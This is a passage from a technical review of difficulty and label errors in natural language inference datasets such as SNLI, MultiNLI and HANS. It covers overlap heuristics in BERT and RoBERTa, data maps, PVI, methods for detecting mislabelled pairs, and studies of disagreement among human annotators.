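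The low figures in the top row probably exaggerate the models' errors. Rajaee and colleagues acknowledge that SNLI has noisy labels, especially in small groups, and this group is tiny. If workers had mislabeled just 4% or 5% of their word-deletion captions, that alone would produce about as many "non-entailed" pairs with full overlap as SNLI contains. Results on HANS, whose labels follow from its templates, also suggest this. RoBERTa was right on 48.2% of the non-entailed pairs in HANS and BERT on 29.3%, but the two scored almost equally badly on the SNLI pairs.

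When a pair shares no words, RoBERTa scores 15.6 points higher than BERT on entailments and 1.6 points lower on the other pairs. If RoBERTa only predicted non-entailment less often, its loss would be about as large as its gain. So the reverse bias, too, is more than a preference for one answer, and much of BERT's difficulty with these entailments must come from not recognizing that different words can describe the same thing.

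The hardest entailments for both models share a few words with the premise, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues found that those sharing none were hardest. The difference may come from measuring overlap as a percentage of the hypothesis's words instead of counting shared words. A hypothesis needs at least six words to have an overlap above zero but under 20%, and long entailments are unusual in SNLI. A hypothesis with no overlap can be as short as "People are outside."

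Rajaee and colleagues also tried three training methods meant to reduce reliance on surface clues. Product of experts, in which the main model learns less from examples that a small model already solves, helped BERT most on non-entailed HANS pairs. It raised accuracy on those pairs from 29.3% to 62.2% but lowered it on entailed ones from 98.5% to 71.6%, so overall accuracy improved by only three points. None of the methods helped with low overlap. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) found a similar trade-off with training that emphasized word order, which improved results on non-entailed HANS pairs but lowered accuracy on entailed lexical overlap pairs.

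To find out where the bias comes from, Rajaee and colleagues prompted BERT to fill in "yes", "maybe" or "no" between the two sentences before any training on inference. It scored 57.5% on entailed HANS pairs and 53.1% on non-entailed ones. After training on 32 MultiNLI examples, it scored 98.3% and 3.3%. They conclude that the bias arises in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. But a bias would be hard to detect in a model that scores barely above chance before fine-tuning. At SNLI's rate, 32 random pairs would include about one hypothesis made entirely of premise words, which is hardly enough to teach the heuristic from scratch. More likely, BERT learned in pretraining to represent how similar two sentences are, and fine-tuning quickly linked that similarity to the entailment label.

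### Later and larger models

HANS is still difficult for BERT. In *UNMASK* (2026), ordinary BERT models were right on 9.5% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, 1.4% of the subsequence pairs and 5.3% of the constituent pairs. The best method that left accuracy on entailed pairs intact raised these to 55%, 19% and 35%. Such results depend heavily on chance, since the standard deviation across three training runs was over 18 points for the lexical overlap pairs. Ordinary BERT's average accuracy on HANS's non-entailed pairs was about 5% in *UNMASK*, 12% in McCoy and colleagues' experiments and 29% in Rajaee and colleagues'.

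Giving a model the sentence structure directly may not remove the problem. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) trained models on graphs that record who does what to whom, instead of on the sentences. The graphs for "The judge advised the scientist" and "The scientist advised the judge" share nearly all their parts, and the paper suggests that overlap between graphs may have become a new shortcut.

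Large language models can attempt HANS without any fine-tuning. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and three Mistral models, all without the additional training that turns a language model into an assistant. The models did poorly on HANS when the prompt contained no solved examples. One example helped a good deal, and the gains leveled off at around ten. Larger models did better. Madaan and colleagues also trained two models from scratch, and the one with 8 billion parameters was still at chance on HANS after two trillion tokens of text. They found almost no HANS examples in the training text, so memorization is an unlikely explanation for good scores. The reported scores are overall accuracies, so they don't show how much of the remaining error comes from the old heuristics.

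Newer models can also answer many inference questions from damaged text. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) removed all nouns or all verbs from MultiNLI pairs and measured how much of a model's margin over chance survived:

| Model | Accuracy on intact text | Margin kept without nouns | Margin kept without verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 64% |
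| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 50% |

GPT-4o thus labels about 60% of the pairs correctly without nouns, compared with a third for guessing. The remaining words may legitimately determine some of these labels. In other cases, a model may rely on clues such as negation, or may have memorized pairs that have been public for years. Removing words can also change a model's bias toward particular answers. GPT-4o gave its most frequent answer to 65% of the pairs without nouns, up from 38% with them. The figures for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are corrected for this bias. By raw accuracy, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would seem to keep only 22% of its margin.

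## How examples behave in training, and which hard ones are mislabelled

A low PVI could mean that a pair is too hard for the model or that its label is wrong. The model's behavior during training helps distinguish the two cases. Training usually takes several passes through the data, called epochs. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, recorded the probability a model gave each training example's gold label after every epoch.

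### Data maps

They summarize these probabilities in two numbers. If *p*ₑ is the probability of the gold label after epoch *e*, and there are *E* epochs, then confidence is the mean:

μ = (1/*E*) Σ *p*ₑ

Variability is the standard deviation:

σ = √( (1/*E*) Σ (*p*ₑ − μ)² )

Here are three invented pairs, each followed over six epochs:

| Pair | Probability of the gold label after each epoch | Confidence | Variability |
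|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.90, 0.40, 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.05, 0.02, 0.03, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

For pair B, the six probabilities add up to 3.3, so their mean is 0.55. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.415. Dividing by six gives 0.069, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is 0.26.

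A data map plots every training example with variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical axis. Swayamdipta and colleagues describe three regions:

- Easy-to-learn examples, like A, have high confidence and low variability. Most of SNLI is here, including a pair in which musicians play on a street and the hypothesis has a kid at a drive-through.
- Ambiguous examples, like B, have high variability. The word refers to the model's indecision, and the sentences themselves may be clear.
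- Hard-to-learn examples, like C, have low confidence and low variability. The model keeps preferring another label.

The map of SNLI is bell-shaped, partly because an example's confidence limits its variability. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so an example with confidence μ can't have a variability above √(μ(1 − μ)). This limit is 0.5 at a confidence of 0.5 and 0.17 at a confidence of 0.97.

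An example's region can change with the model. Swayamdipta and colleagues used RoBERTa-large for their main maps and found that weaker models produce maps of a similar shape with less distinct regions. Different random seeds gave fairly similar values on WinoGrande, a dataset of fill-in-the-blank puzzles that require common sense, where the correlations between runs averaged at least 0.75.

### Training on a third of SNLI

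To find out what each region contributes, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large from scratch on a third of SNLI, about 183,000 pairs, chosen by confidence or variability. They tested it on SNLI and on NLI Diagnostics, a set of 1,105 handcrafted pairs covering particular kinds of inference. Bishnu and Gondoputro (2022), in *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps*, repeated the SNLI part with a smaller model, DistilRoBERTa, which they also used to build the map.

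| Training data | RoBERTa-large, SNLI test | RoBERTa-large, NLI Diagnostics | DistilRoBERTa, SNLI test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 92.0% | 61.8% | 89.8% |
| Random third | 91.3% | 60.4% | 87.9% |
| Easiest third | – | – | 82.9% |
| Most ambiguous third | 92.2% | 63.5% | 88.9% |
| Hardest third | 91.8% | 62.0% | 58.6% |

SNLI contains a lot of redundancy, since training RoBERTa-large on a random third of it lowers the score by less than a point. Training on the most ambiguous third does as well as training on the full set when tested on SNLI, and scores 1.7 points higher on NLI Diagnostics. That gain is only about 19 pairs, and the RoBERTa-large figures are the best of three runs. But the most ambiguous third also beat the full training set for MultiNLI, WinoGrande and a question-answering dataset when models were tested on data from outside the dataset they were trained on, so the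 effect is probably real. On NLI Diagnostics, the gain was largest for word meaning (from 54.6% to 58.5%), and there was none for sentences that test who did what to whom (67.9% with either training set).

The two models' results for the hardest third differ sharply. DistilRoBERTa did even worse, at 40.2%, when half of its reduced training set was hard-to-learn and half ambiguous. One possible reason is that selecting for low confidence favors pairs on which SNLI's usual clues mislead, and a model that sees little else may learn to associate those clues with the wrong labels. This doesn't explain why RoBERTa-large coped, but its ranking of the pairs was different, and reporting the best of three runs would hide any that failed.

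Training on ambiguous examples alone doesn't always work. On WinoGrande, RoBERTa-large did no better than chance when trained on the most ambiguous 17% of the data. Replacing a tenth of these examples with easy ones made it more accurate than training on a random sample of the same size.

### Using confidence to find wrong labels

Swayamdipta and colleagues suspected that many hard-to-learn examples were mislabeled. They first tested this on WinoGrande by flipping the labels of 1% of the examples, chosen from the easy-to-learn region because the original labels there were probably right. After retraining, the flipped examples had moved toward low confidence. A simple classifier given only each example's confidence could then separate flipped from unflipped examples perfectly in a balanced test. When it was given variability instead, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell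 to 70%.

A similar classifier flagged about 15,000 of SNLI's training pairs as mislabeled. To check its accuracy, two of the researchers relabeled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged pairs without seeing the original labels. They judged 76% of the flagged pairs to be mislabeled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 4% of the unflagged pairs. In one hard-to-learn pair, photographers take pictures of a girl, and the hypothesis that the photographer is taking a picture of a boy is labeled as entailed. In another, pedestrians walk down a street past a bar, and the gold label for the hypothesis that they are outside is contradiction.

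The 15,000 flagged pairs would make up only 8% of the hardest third, so most of the labels in that third are presumably correct. This helps explain how a model could learn from it at all.

Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, added human labelling errors to SNLI and other datasets, and found them harder to detect than artificial noise. They also found that fine-tuning a model and sorting examples it hasn't trained on by its loss detects errors better than more complex methods. The loss is the negative log probability the model gives the gold label. Because SNLI's labels are balanced, sorting by loss gives almost the same order as sorting by PVI.

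Testing on unseen examples seems to matter when using PVI to find mislabelled pairs. Anand, Tan and Minakova (2023), in *Influence Scores at Scale for Efficient Language Data Sampling*, randomly changed up to 30% of SNLI's training labels and computed PVI for the training pairs. At the highest noise level, only 6% of the mislabelled pairs had a negative PVI. A model that simply learned how often labels were wrong would give these labels a probability of about 0.15, or a PVI of −1.2 bits, so nearly all of them should have had a negative PVI. The most likely explanation is that the small BERT model in this experiment had memorized many of the wrong labels.

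### The ten hardest test pairs

PVI and confidence both depend on the probability of the gold label, so they largely agree. Ethayarajh and colleagues drew a data map of SNLI's test set by scoring it with DistilBERT after each training epoch, and PVI closely followed the confidence axis. Among the most extreme 10% of pairs for each region, mean PVI was highest in the easy-to-learn group and lowest in the hard-to-learn group.

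The two measures differ most for ambiguous pairs. Pair B, an invented example, would have a PVI of 1.43 bits if training stopped after the fourth epoch and 0.26 bits if it stopped after the fifth, whereas its position on a data map reflects all six epochs.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also list the ten test pairs with the lowest PVI for BERT and consider some of them mislabeled. The table shortens the sentences and sorts the pairs by their most likely problem:

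| Premise | Hypothesis | Gold label | PVI (bits) | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A boy in summer clothes feeds a reindeer. | A boy alien is dressed for summer. | entailment | −8.5 | wrong label |
| Two skateboarders race. | Two snowboarders race. | entailment | −8.1 | wrong label |
| A woman in a colorful outfit is laughing. | The woman is not laughing. | entailment | −7.9 | wrong label |
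| An older man is building a deck. | He wears overalls, and the deck is red. | entailment | −7.7 | wrong label |
| A man in a black bandanna has just bowled. | The bandana is expensive. | contradiction | −7.7 | wrong label |
| Twenty-five people are marching. | A man plays the trombone on the sidewalk. | neutral | −10.0 | doubtful scene |
| A woman holds an infant. | A person is watching TV. | neutral | −9.6 | doubtful scene |
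| A person swims in a pool. | A person embraces the cold. | neutral | −9.2 | doubtful scene |
| Two girls kiss a man on the cheeks. | Two girls kiss. | contradiction | −7.6 | two readings |
| Women enjoy a game of table tennis. | Women are playing ping pong. | entailment | −8.7 | needs a synonym |

Only the last pair clearly tests something the model hasn't learned. SNLI assumes that both sentences describe the same photo, so two different sports count as a contradiction. A model that hasn't learned that table tennis and ping pong are the same sport will probably predict contradiction, which is wrong.

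The "doubtful scene" labels depend on what else might be in the photo. The trombonist could be one of the marchers or a bystander, so the pair is neutral. A reader who expects both captions to describe the main subject would call it a contradiction, and BERT presumably predicted the same label. In the kissing pair, the hypothesis follows from the premise if "kiss" means only that the girls kiss somebody, but the contradiction label is reasonable if it means that they kiss each other.

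When the label is wrong, a low PVI penalizes the model for being right. For the woman who is laughing,

log₂ *p* = −7.9 − 1.585 ≈ −9.49,

so *p* is about 0.0014. BERT gave the wrong gold label roughly one chance in 700. Such errors can noticeably lower the average. If 2% of the test labels were wrong and BERT gave each of them this probability, they would account for 0.19 of the 0.40 bits by which BERT falls short of the maximum on SNLI. Most errors are probably less extreme, but some of SNLI's measured difficulty must come from its labels.

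A majority vote evidently doesn't catch every mistake. All ten pairs went through validation, so at least three of five people must have marked "The woman is not laughing" as entailed.

### How many labels are wrong

The validation votes imply that about 45,000 of SNLI's unchecked training labels, or 8.8%, would not win a majority if annotators voted on them. Some of those labels would still be defensible, and some labels that did win a majority would be wrong.

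Two other checks give similar figures. Proebsting and Poliak disagreed with 7.3% of the SNLI labels they checked. The data-map experiment suggests that about 11,000 of the 15,000 pairs the classifier flagged are bad. If the 4% found in the sample of unflagged pairs is typical, about 20,000 of the rest are bad too. The total would then be around 6% of the training set, and the classifier would have missed more bad pairs than it found. But the 4% is only two pairs out of 50, and the true rate among unflagged pairs could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%.

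A reasonable guess is therefore that 6% to 9% of SNLI's training labels are wrong or disputable, though none of these estimates cleanly separates wrong labels from disputable ones.

Relabeling projects report higher numbers because they also changed the task. *Similarity between Units of Natural Language* (2022) relabeled part of SNLI under stricter rules meant to exclude inferences that rest on stereotyped ideas, and 20% of the labels changed. RoBERTa scored 91.9% on the original test labels and 81.5% on the new ones. Fine-tuning it on relabeled pairs raised its accuracy on the new labels by only 0.37 points, which is probably a single pair, since all the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/270.

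*e-SNLI-VE* (2020) examined SNLI-VE, a version of SNLI that replaces each caption used as a premise with the photo it describes. In a sample of 150 neutral pairs, 31% of the labels were wrong. Most of these labels may have been right for the captions, since a photo can settle a question that its caption leaves open. After crowd workers relabeled the neutral pairs, the researchers still disagreed with 18 of the 150 labels and attributed 12 of those disagreements to ambiguity.

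### Hard pairs in SNLI and in ANLI

Label errors make up a large share of SNLI's hardest pairs, but this isn't true of every inference dataset. Snijders, Kiela and Margatina (2023) found this difference in *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference* while studying active learning, in which a model helps choose the examples that people label next. They combined 20,000 training pairs each from SNLI; ANLI, whose writers tried to fool a model; and WANLI, which people and a language model created together. Each selection method started with 500 labeled pairs and added 500 more in each of seven rounds. None consistently beat picking pairs at random.

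Based on a data map of the pool, the reason may be that the methods that look for pairs the model is uncertain about picked many hard-to-learn ones. Snijders and colleagues call a pair "impossible" if the model's confidence is at most 0.25, and they read some from each dataset.

In SNLI and WANLI, the impossible pairs tended to have wrong labels or no clear answer. One SNLI premise describes a skier on the edge of a ramp, and the hypothesis that the skier was on the edge of the ramp is labelled neutral. In another pair, the premise describes a woman taking out her wallet at a vendor's stand, and the hypothesis is that she is buying something. The gold label is entailment, but the model predicted neutral.

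The impossible ANLI pairs had fewer such problems and seemed to require harder inference. In one pair, the premise gives a baseball player's birth date as March 1989, and the hypothesis is that he is in his forties. The model has to work out his age to reach the correct label, contradiction. Snijders and colleagues present this contrast as an impression from reading examples and do not give a count of errors in each dataset.

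They also trained RoBERTa-large on 4,000 pairs of chosen difficulty from the combined pool:

| Difficulty of the training pairs | SNLI | ANLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and medium | 86.0% | 36.9% | 76.2% |
| Easy, medium and hard | 85.0% | 37.8% | 75.5% |
| Medium and hard | 76.3% | 39.1% | 69.8% |
| Easy, medium, hard and impossible | 79.1% | 38.4% | 73.5% |
| Hard and impossible | 33.6% | 34.0% | 32.7% |

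Hard pairs helped on ANLI and hurt on SNLI. But the ANLI gains were small, and all the ANLI scores were close to the one third expected from guessing. When trained only on hard and impossible pairs, the model learned nothing useful. RoBERTa-large did reach 91.8% after training on SNLI's hardest third, but that set was 46 times larger, and much of it would not have been hard by the standard used here.

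### Separating errors from disagreement

Low confidence doesn't distinguish a wrong label from one that some careful readers would defend. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, therefore asked annotators to judge their own reasons:

1. Four annotators give each pair one or more labels and write a one-sentence explanation for each label.
2. At least a month later, the same people see all the explanations for the pair without names, including their own, and judge whether each one makes sense for its label.
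3. A label counts as an error if everyone who explained it now rejects their own explanation.

In one pair, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose entailment, two chose neutral and one chose contradiction. The method depends on annotators recognizing their own mistakes, and those who had chosen entailment and contradiction later rejected their own explanations, so only neutral survived. The other three annotators all rejected the explanation for entailment, but two of the three who judged the explanation for contradiction accepted it, even though the annotator who wrote it had not.

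Weber-Genzel and colleagues applied the method to 500 pairs from MultiNLI, not SNLI. They found 129 errors among 878 labels, or 15%, leaving an average of 1.5 labels per pair. The pairs came from a collection chosen for disagreement among annotators, so the error rate is weak evidence about MultiNLI as a whole and weaker evidence about SNLI. The results do show that the same pair can have both mistaken and defensible labels.

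Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed these annotations in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. The odds that a label departed from the consensus were nine times higher for pairs they classed as ambiguous, while word overlap made no clear difference. The ninefold figure is partly circular, because they used the annotations to identify ambiguous pairs. It is more informative that annotators were somewhat less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous pairs, which makes disagreement with the majority a poor sign that someone made a mistake.

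### Error detection with written explanations

Having four people explain and review every label is expensive, so *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) uses language models for both jobs. A model writes explanations for each of the three labels, then scores from 0 to 1 how well each explanation supports its label. If every explanation for a label scores below a threshold, the label counts as an error. The paper tests this method with two Llama and two Qwen models, but only on the 500 MultiNLI pairs from *VariErr NLI*.

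The models could justify almost anything. Three of the four wrote explanations for all three labels on every pair, whereas the human annotators together used 1.76 labels per pair. The scoring step therefore has to do most of the work. When Zuo and colleagues ranked the human labels from most to least suspicious, the results were as follows:

| Ranking method | Errors among the 100 most suspicious labels | Average precision |
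|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 | 14.7% |
| Data-map confidence | 23.7 | 22.8% |
| Llama-70B, shown all four models' explanations | 31 | 26.8% |

This was the only one of twelve combinations of model and prompt with a higher average precision than the data map. Even so, of the labels it ranked as most suspicious, the people who assigned them stood by more than two thirds.

The data map looked far better in the SNLI check, where 76% of the flagged pairs had problems. Ambiguous pairs counted as successes in that check, while a defensible minority label counts as correct in this test. The SNLI classifier could also pick the most extreme cases from over half a million pairs.

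Zuo and colleagues then removed the suspected errors from the human labels, fine-tuned RoBERTa on the rest and compared its predictions with the labels of 100 crowd workers per pair. Removing the errors that annotators had flagged in their own work lowered the F1 score from 0.625 to 0.613, while removing those that Llama-70B had flagged raised it to 0.676. This is weaker evidence for the models than it seems, because the crowd's labels also contain mistakes, and a method can lose points for removing a mistake that the crowd also makes. On a second measure, which compares the full distributions of labels, removing the errors flagged by Llama-70B gave a slightly worse match than keeping all the labels.

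### What discarding hard pairs costs

Even if hard-to-learn pairs are often mislabeled, deleting them from SNLI would also remove correctly labeled exceptions, which can be just as hard to learn. For example, nearly all hypotheses containing "Nobody" are contradictions. Bishnu and Gondoputro found one, "Nobody is standing", that was wrongly marked neutral after a premise in which a man is standing. But "Nobody is in the room" does follow from "The room is empty". A model that relies on "Nobody" to predict contradiction would give both gold labels a low probability, and deleting both pairs would make the word an even more reliable clue.

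In the human check, about a quarter of the flagged pairs were neither mislabeled nor ambiguous. Deleting all 15,000 would therefore discard roughly 3,600 good pairs, probably including many of the unusual ones that are most useful for training a model.

Anand and colleagues tested the effect of removing growing shares of SNLI's training data according to five difficulty scores, including PVI. For most of the scores, removing the hardest pairs hurt accuracy more than removing the easiest. The best score was based on how much the model's sensitivity to its input varied. Removing the easiest 45% of pairs by that score lowered accuracy only from 85.5% to 85.0%. The pairs with the lowest PVI included only a few wrong labels, and accuracy fell quickly once the deletions went further.

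Snijders and colleagues had more success with deletion. They multiplied each pair's confidence by its variability and removed the quarter of the pool with the lowest products. Accuracy then rose by 0.5 to 2.2 points on SNLI and MultiNLI for the two methods that pick uncertain pairs. Those methods had the most to gain because they had tended to select bad pairs. The filter is imprecise, however, because a very easy pair with almost no variability also gets a low product.

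Relabeling avoids most of this trade-off. At the rates found in the human check, a reviewer who reread the 15,000 flagged SNLI pairs would find problems in about 11,000 of them, compared with about 600 of 15,000 unflagged pairs. The good pairs would stay in the training set, and the reviewer could mark pairs as ambiguous instead of forcing a single label on them.

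## Examples that are hard for people

A pair with a correct label can still be hard for people. Readers may be slow or unsure, they may often choose the wrong label, or they may disagree because more than one answer is defensible. Researchers have called all of these "difficulty", although a pair can have one of them without the others.

### Hesitation and error

Time and confidence are the most direct signs of hesitation. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020), paid crowd workers took a median of about 10 seconds to label each SNLI pair and 13 seconds to label each MultiNLI pair.

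In *Annotation Difficulties in Natural Language Inference*, Kalouli, Real and colleagues asked nine graduate students to label 100 pairs, half from SNLI and half from SICK, and to rate the difficulty of labeling each pair from 1 to 5. Three students used SNLI's guidelines, three used revised guidelines that say more about problems such as coreference, and three had only brief definitions of the labels. The table compares agreement on the pairs that each group rated unusually hard with agreement on the rest.

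| Guidelines | Mean difficulty rating | Agreement, pairs rated hard | Agreement, other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI's | 2.14 | 20.6 | 72.1 |
| Revised | 1.95 | 35.3 | 70.5 |
| Definitions only | 1.50 | 23.3 | 51.5 |

The students agreed much less on the pairs they found hard. But of all the groups, the students given only definitions found the task easiest and agreed least on the pairs they didn't find hard. Apparently, a judgment can feel easy because the reader hasn't noticed there is a choice to make. Each group had only three students, so some of the differences between groups may come from the individuals.

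People can also disagree without feeling unsure. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) collected five labels for each of 225 SNLI pairs and asked the annotators to rate their confidence from 1 to 6. Average confidence was still 4.67 when the annotators split three to two, compared with 5.39 when all five agreed.

Errors are easiest to count on pairs with an obvious answer. To find such pairs, Nie and colleagues collected 50 labels for each candidate and kept those on which more than 95% of people agreed. About 40% of applicants failed an entry test made up of five of these pairs. After some practice, the remaining workers matched the consensus about 92% of the time.

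If SNLI's original annotators made independent mistakes at the same 8% rate, about a third of completely clear pairs would have at least one wrong vote (1 − 0.92⁵ = 0.34), and about 5% would have exactly two. SNLI's validators were a small, trusted group and may have been more careful, but a three-to-two vote still doesn't prove that a pair has two defensible readings.

### Estimating difficulty and ability together

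Item response theory (IRT) is a statistical method used in scoring standardized tests such as the SAT. From one set of answers, it estimates both how hard each question is and how able each person is. The probability that a person answers a question correctly is

*p* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Here *θ* is the person's ability, on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The question's difficulty, *b*, is on the same scale. Its discrimination, *a*, is how steeply the probability of a correct answer rises as ability passes *b*, and *c* is the chance of guessing correctly. If *c* is 0, a person whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

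Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) applied this method to 180 SNLI pairs in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*. All five original annotators had agreed on half of the pairs, and four of five had agreed on the other half. About 1,000 crowd workers labeled each half, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the gold label. The researchers found no significant guessing in the pairs they kept, so *c* is 0.

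A follow-up paper, *Understanding Deep Learning Performance through an Examination of Test Set Difficulty* (Lalor, Wu and colleagues, 2017), lists the difficulty of the four pairs below, shortened here. The last column gives the probability that an average worker chooses the gold label, assuming a discrimination of 1.5, which is within the range found for these pairs.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Gold label | Difficulty | Average worker |
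|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little girl eats a sucker. | A child eats candy. | entailment | −2.74 | 98% |
| Two girls dance on a bridge. | The girls are sisters. | neutral | −1.92 | 95% |
| Nine men in tuxedos sing. | Nine women in dresses sing. | contradiction | 0.08 | 47% |
| People watch a tournament in a stadium. | The people sit outside on the grass. | contradiction | 0.51 | 32% |

For the stadium pair, the calculation is

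*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5(0 − 0.51))) = 1 / (1 + e^0.765) = 0.32.

A worker one standard deviation above average would have a 68% chance.

Both hard pairs use simple words and grammar. But the men and the women could be two different groups, and some stadiums have lawn seating, so the pairs are clear contradictions only if the reader assumes that the sentences describe the same photo and that nothing unusual is going on. According to the follow-up, workers were asked whether the hypothesis was true if the premise was, with no mention of a photo, so they may not have known that both sentences should describe the same one. This could also explain why agreement fell most for contradictions. Kappa for contradiction was 0.77 in SNLI's original validation. In the follow-up, it was 0.59 for pairs with five original votes for the gold label and 0.37 for those with four. Lalor and colleagues suggest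 that readers made different assumptions about facts such as coreference.

Agreement among all five people did not guarantee that a larger group would agree. For 18% of the originally unanimous pairs, no label received two thirds of the roughly 1,000 new votes.

The discrimination value can help separate error from disagreement. If a pair is hard but has one defensible answer, workers who do well on other pairs should get it right more often. If it has two defensible answers, skill should matter less and the curve should be flat. Lalor and colleagues removed pairs whose curves were flat or didn't fit the model, which left 124 of the 180. But a flat curve can have other causes. In one removed pair, a couple stands back to back and the hypothesis is that two people are facing away from each other, which seems clear. "Ability" here also means agreement with SNLI's gold labels, so workers who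 share SNLI's conventions will score higher.

### The same accuracy, a different ability

Lalor and colleagues then gave the remaining pairs to an LSTM trained on SNLI and placed it on the same ability scales as the workers. Each label has its own scale because their analysis had suggested that recognizing each label is a separate ability. They built no scale for entailments with four of five votes because no statistical model fit the workers' answers. The accuracies come from a larger set of SNLI pairs of the same kind.

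| Pairs | LSTM's accuracy | Ability | Percentile among workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, unanimous | 96.5% | −0.13 | 45th |
| Neutral, unanimous | 88.0% | 0.42 | 66th |
| Contradiction, unanimous | 87.9% | 1.54 | 94th |
| Neutral, four of five | 83.0% | 0.44 | 67th |
| Contradiction, four of five | 78.9% | 1.78 | 96th |

On unanimous pairs, the LSTM was equally accurate for neutral and contradiction, but that accuracy put it somewhat above the average worker for neutral and near the top for contradiction. It was most accurate on entailment, but this put it slightly below the average worker because nearly everyone found these pairs easy. On pairs whose label got four of five votes, its accuracy was lower, but its estimated ability hardly changed. This stability is the method's main advantage, since an ability score should not depend on how easy the test is. Each score is based on only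 20 to 30 pairs, so small differences mean little.

The LSTM probably ranked high on contradictions because it was trained on half a million pairs that follow the one-photo rule, not because it reasons better than the workers, who had seen few or no such pairs.

### More annotators and more context

If annotators disagreed only because of carelessness, more judgments should cluster around a single answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this on 500 pairs, 100 each from SNLI, MultiNLI and three other datasets. Fifty workers judged each pair by moving a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true". Removing unreliable workers and four pairs left an average of 39 judgments for each of 496 pairs.

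Judgments of a pair should form one bell curve if people differ only through random mistakes around one true answer, and two if the pair has two common readings. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted both a single curve and a mixture of curves to part of the judgments for each pair, then checked which better predicted ten judgments they had set aside. An extra curve that only fitted noise would have made these predictions worse. One curve was enough for most pairs, but for 20% of them the mixture had a second curve with more than a fifth of the total weight. In one such pair, people disagreed about whether swatting something means hitting it with force, and in an SNLI pair, about whether two descriptions could fit the same scene.

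So some disagreement is reproducible: another group of people would probably split in a similar way. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski describe their examples as legitimate differences in interpretation, and they seem to be. But a reproducible answer isn't always defensible. If a quarter of readers misread a sentence in the same way, their judgments would also form a second curve. To distinguish a shared misreading from a legitimate interpretation, someone has to examine the reasons for the judgments, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did by having annotators review their own explanations.

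Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether people disagree because isolated sentences lack context, and found that disagreement rose when they added context. They made new pairs by replacing one word in a Wikipedia sentence, then showed workers either the two words alone, the two sentences, or a whole paragraph followed by the second sentence. The variance of the judgments was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. For example, people shown only "boating" and "picnicking" mostly agreed that one neither implies nor rules out the other. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, many people decided that picnicking contradicted it, while others still considered it possible.

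Longer texts also take more effort, so some of the extra variance may come from carelessness. The advantage of fitting a second curve is a better sign of distinct readings than variance is, and it grew from words to sentences but not from sentences to paragraphs. This is reasonable evidence that more context doesn't reliably increase agreement, but weaker evidence that it reduces agreement. None of these pairs came from SNLI.

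### A hundred labels per pair

Slider ratings don't directly show how people would divide among SNLI's three labels. To build ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues collected 100 new labels for each of 1,514 pairs from SNLI's development set and 1,599 from MultiNLI's. They used only pairs whose gold label had received exactly three of the original five votes. These make up about 15% of SNLI's development set.

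The most common new label differed from the gold label for 25% of the SNLI pairs in ChaosNLI and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. The changed SNLI pairs make up 3.8% of the whole development set, but the full share could be higher because the other pairs didn't get new labels.

Two SNLI examples had the same original vote, three for entailment and two for neutral:

| Premise | Hypothesis | The 100 new labels | Label entropy |
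|---|---|---|---|
| A woman wearing headphones sits on a bench. | A woman is listening to music. | 93 neutral, 7 entailment | 0.37 bits |
| A person glides with a huge parachute. | The person is falling to safety with the parachute. | 50 neutral, 50 entailment | 1 bit |

Most people agree about the headphones example, and the original vote produced the wrong label. A larger vote doesn't settle the parachute example, and choosing either gold label would be close to random.

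SNLI's procedure increased the chance of mistakes like the first one. If 7% of people choose entailment, at least three of five random annotators will do so about 0.3% of the time. But the writer's own label counts as one of the five votes, so if the writer intended entailment, only two of the other four annotators have to agree, which happens about 2.7% of the time.

The average label entropy of the SNLI pairs in ChaosNLI is 0.80 bits, about the same as for a 76-to-24 split between two labels. In a pilot study, Nie and colleagues collected 50 labels for each of 100 SNLI pairs whose original labels were unanimous. These pairs had an average entropy of 0.31 bits, about the same as for a 94-to-6 split, and occasional mistakes could explain most of that entropy. ChaosNLI therefore consists mainly of unusually disputed pairs but includes some clear ones.

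### Whether models find the same pairs hard

Models tend to fail on pairs that people disagree about. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that PVI on SNLI is consistent with human judgments of difficulty and is higher for pairs on which annotators agree more. In their follow-up, Lalor and colleagues trained three kinds of neural network on between 100 and 500,000 SNLI pairs. The networks were more likely to label a pair correctly if people found it easy, with any amount of training data. As the training data grew, their odds of being correct also improved faster on easy pairs than on hard ones.

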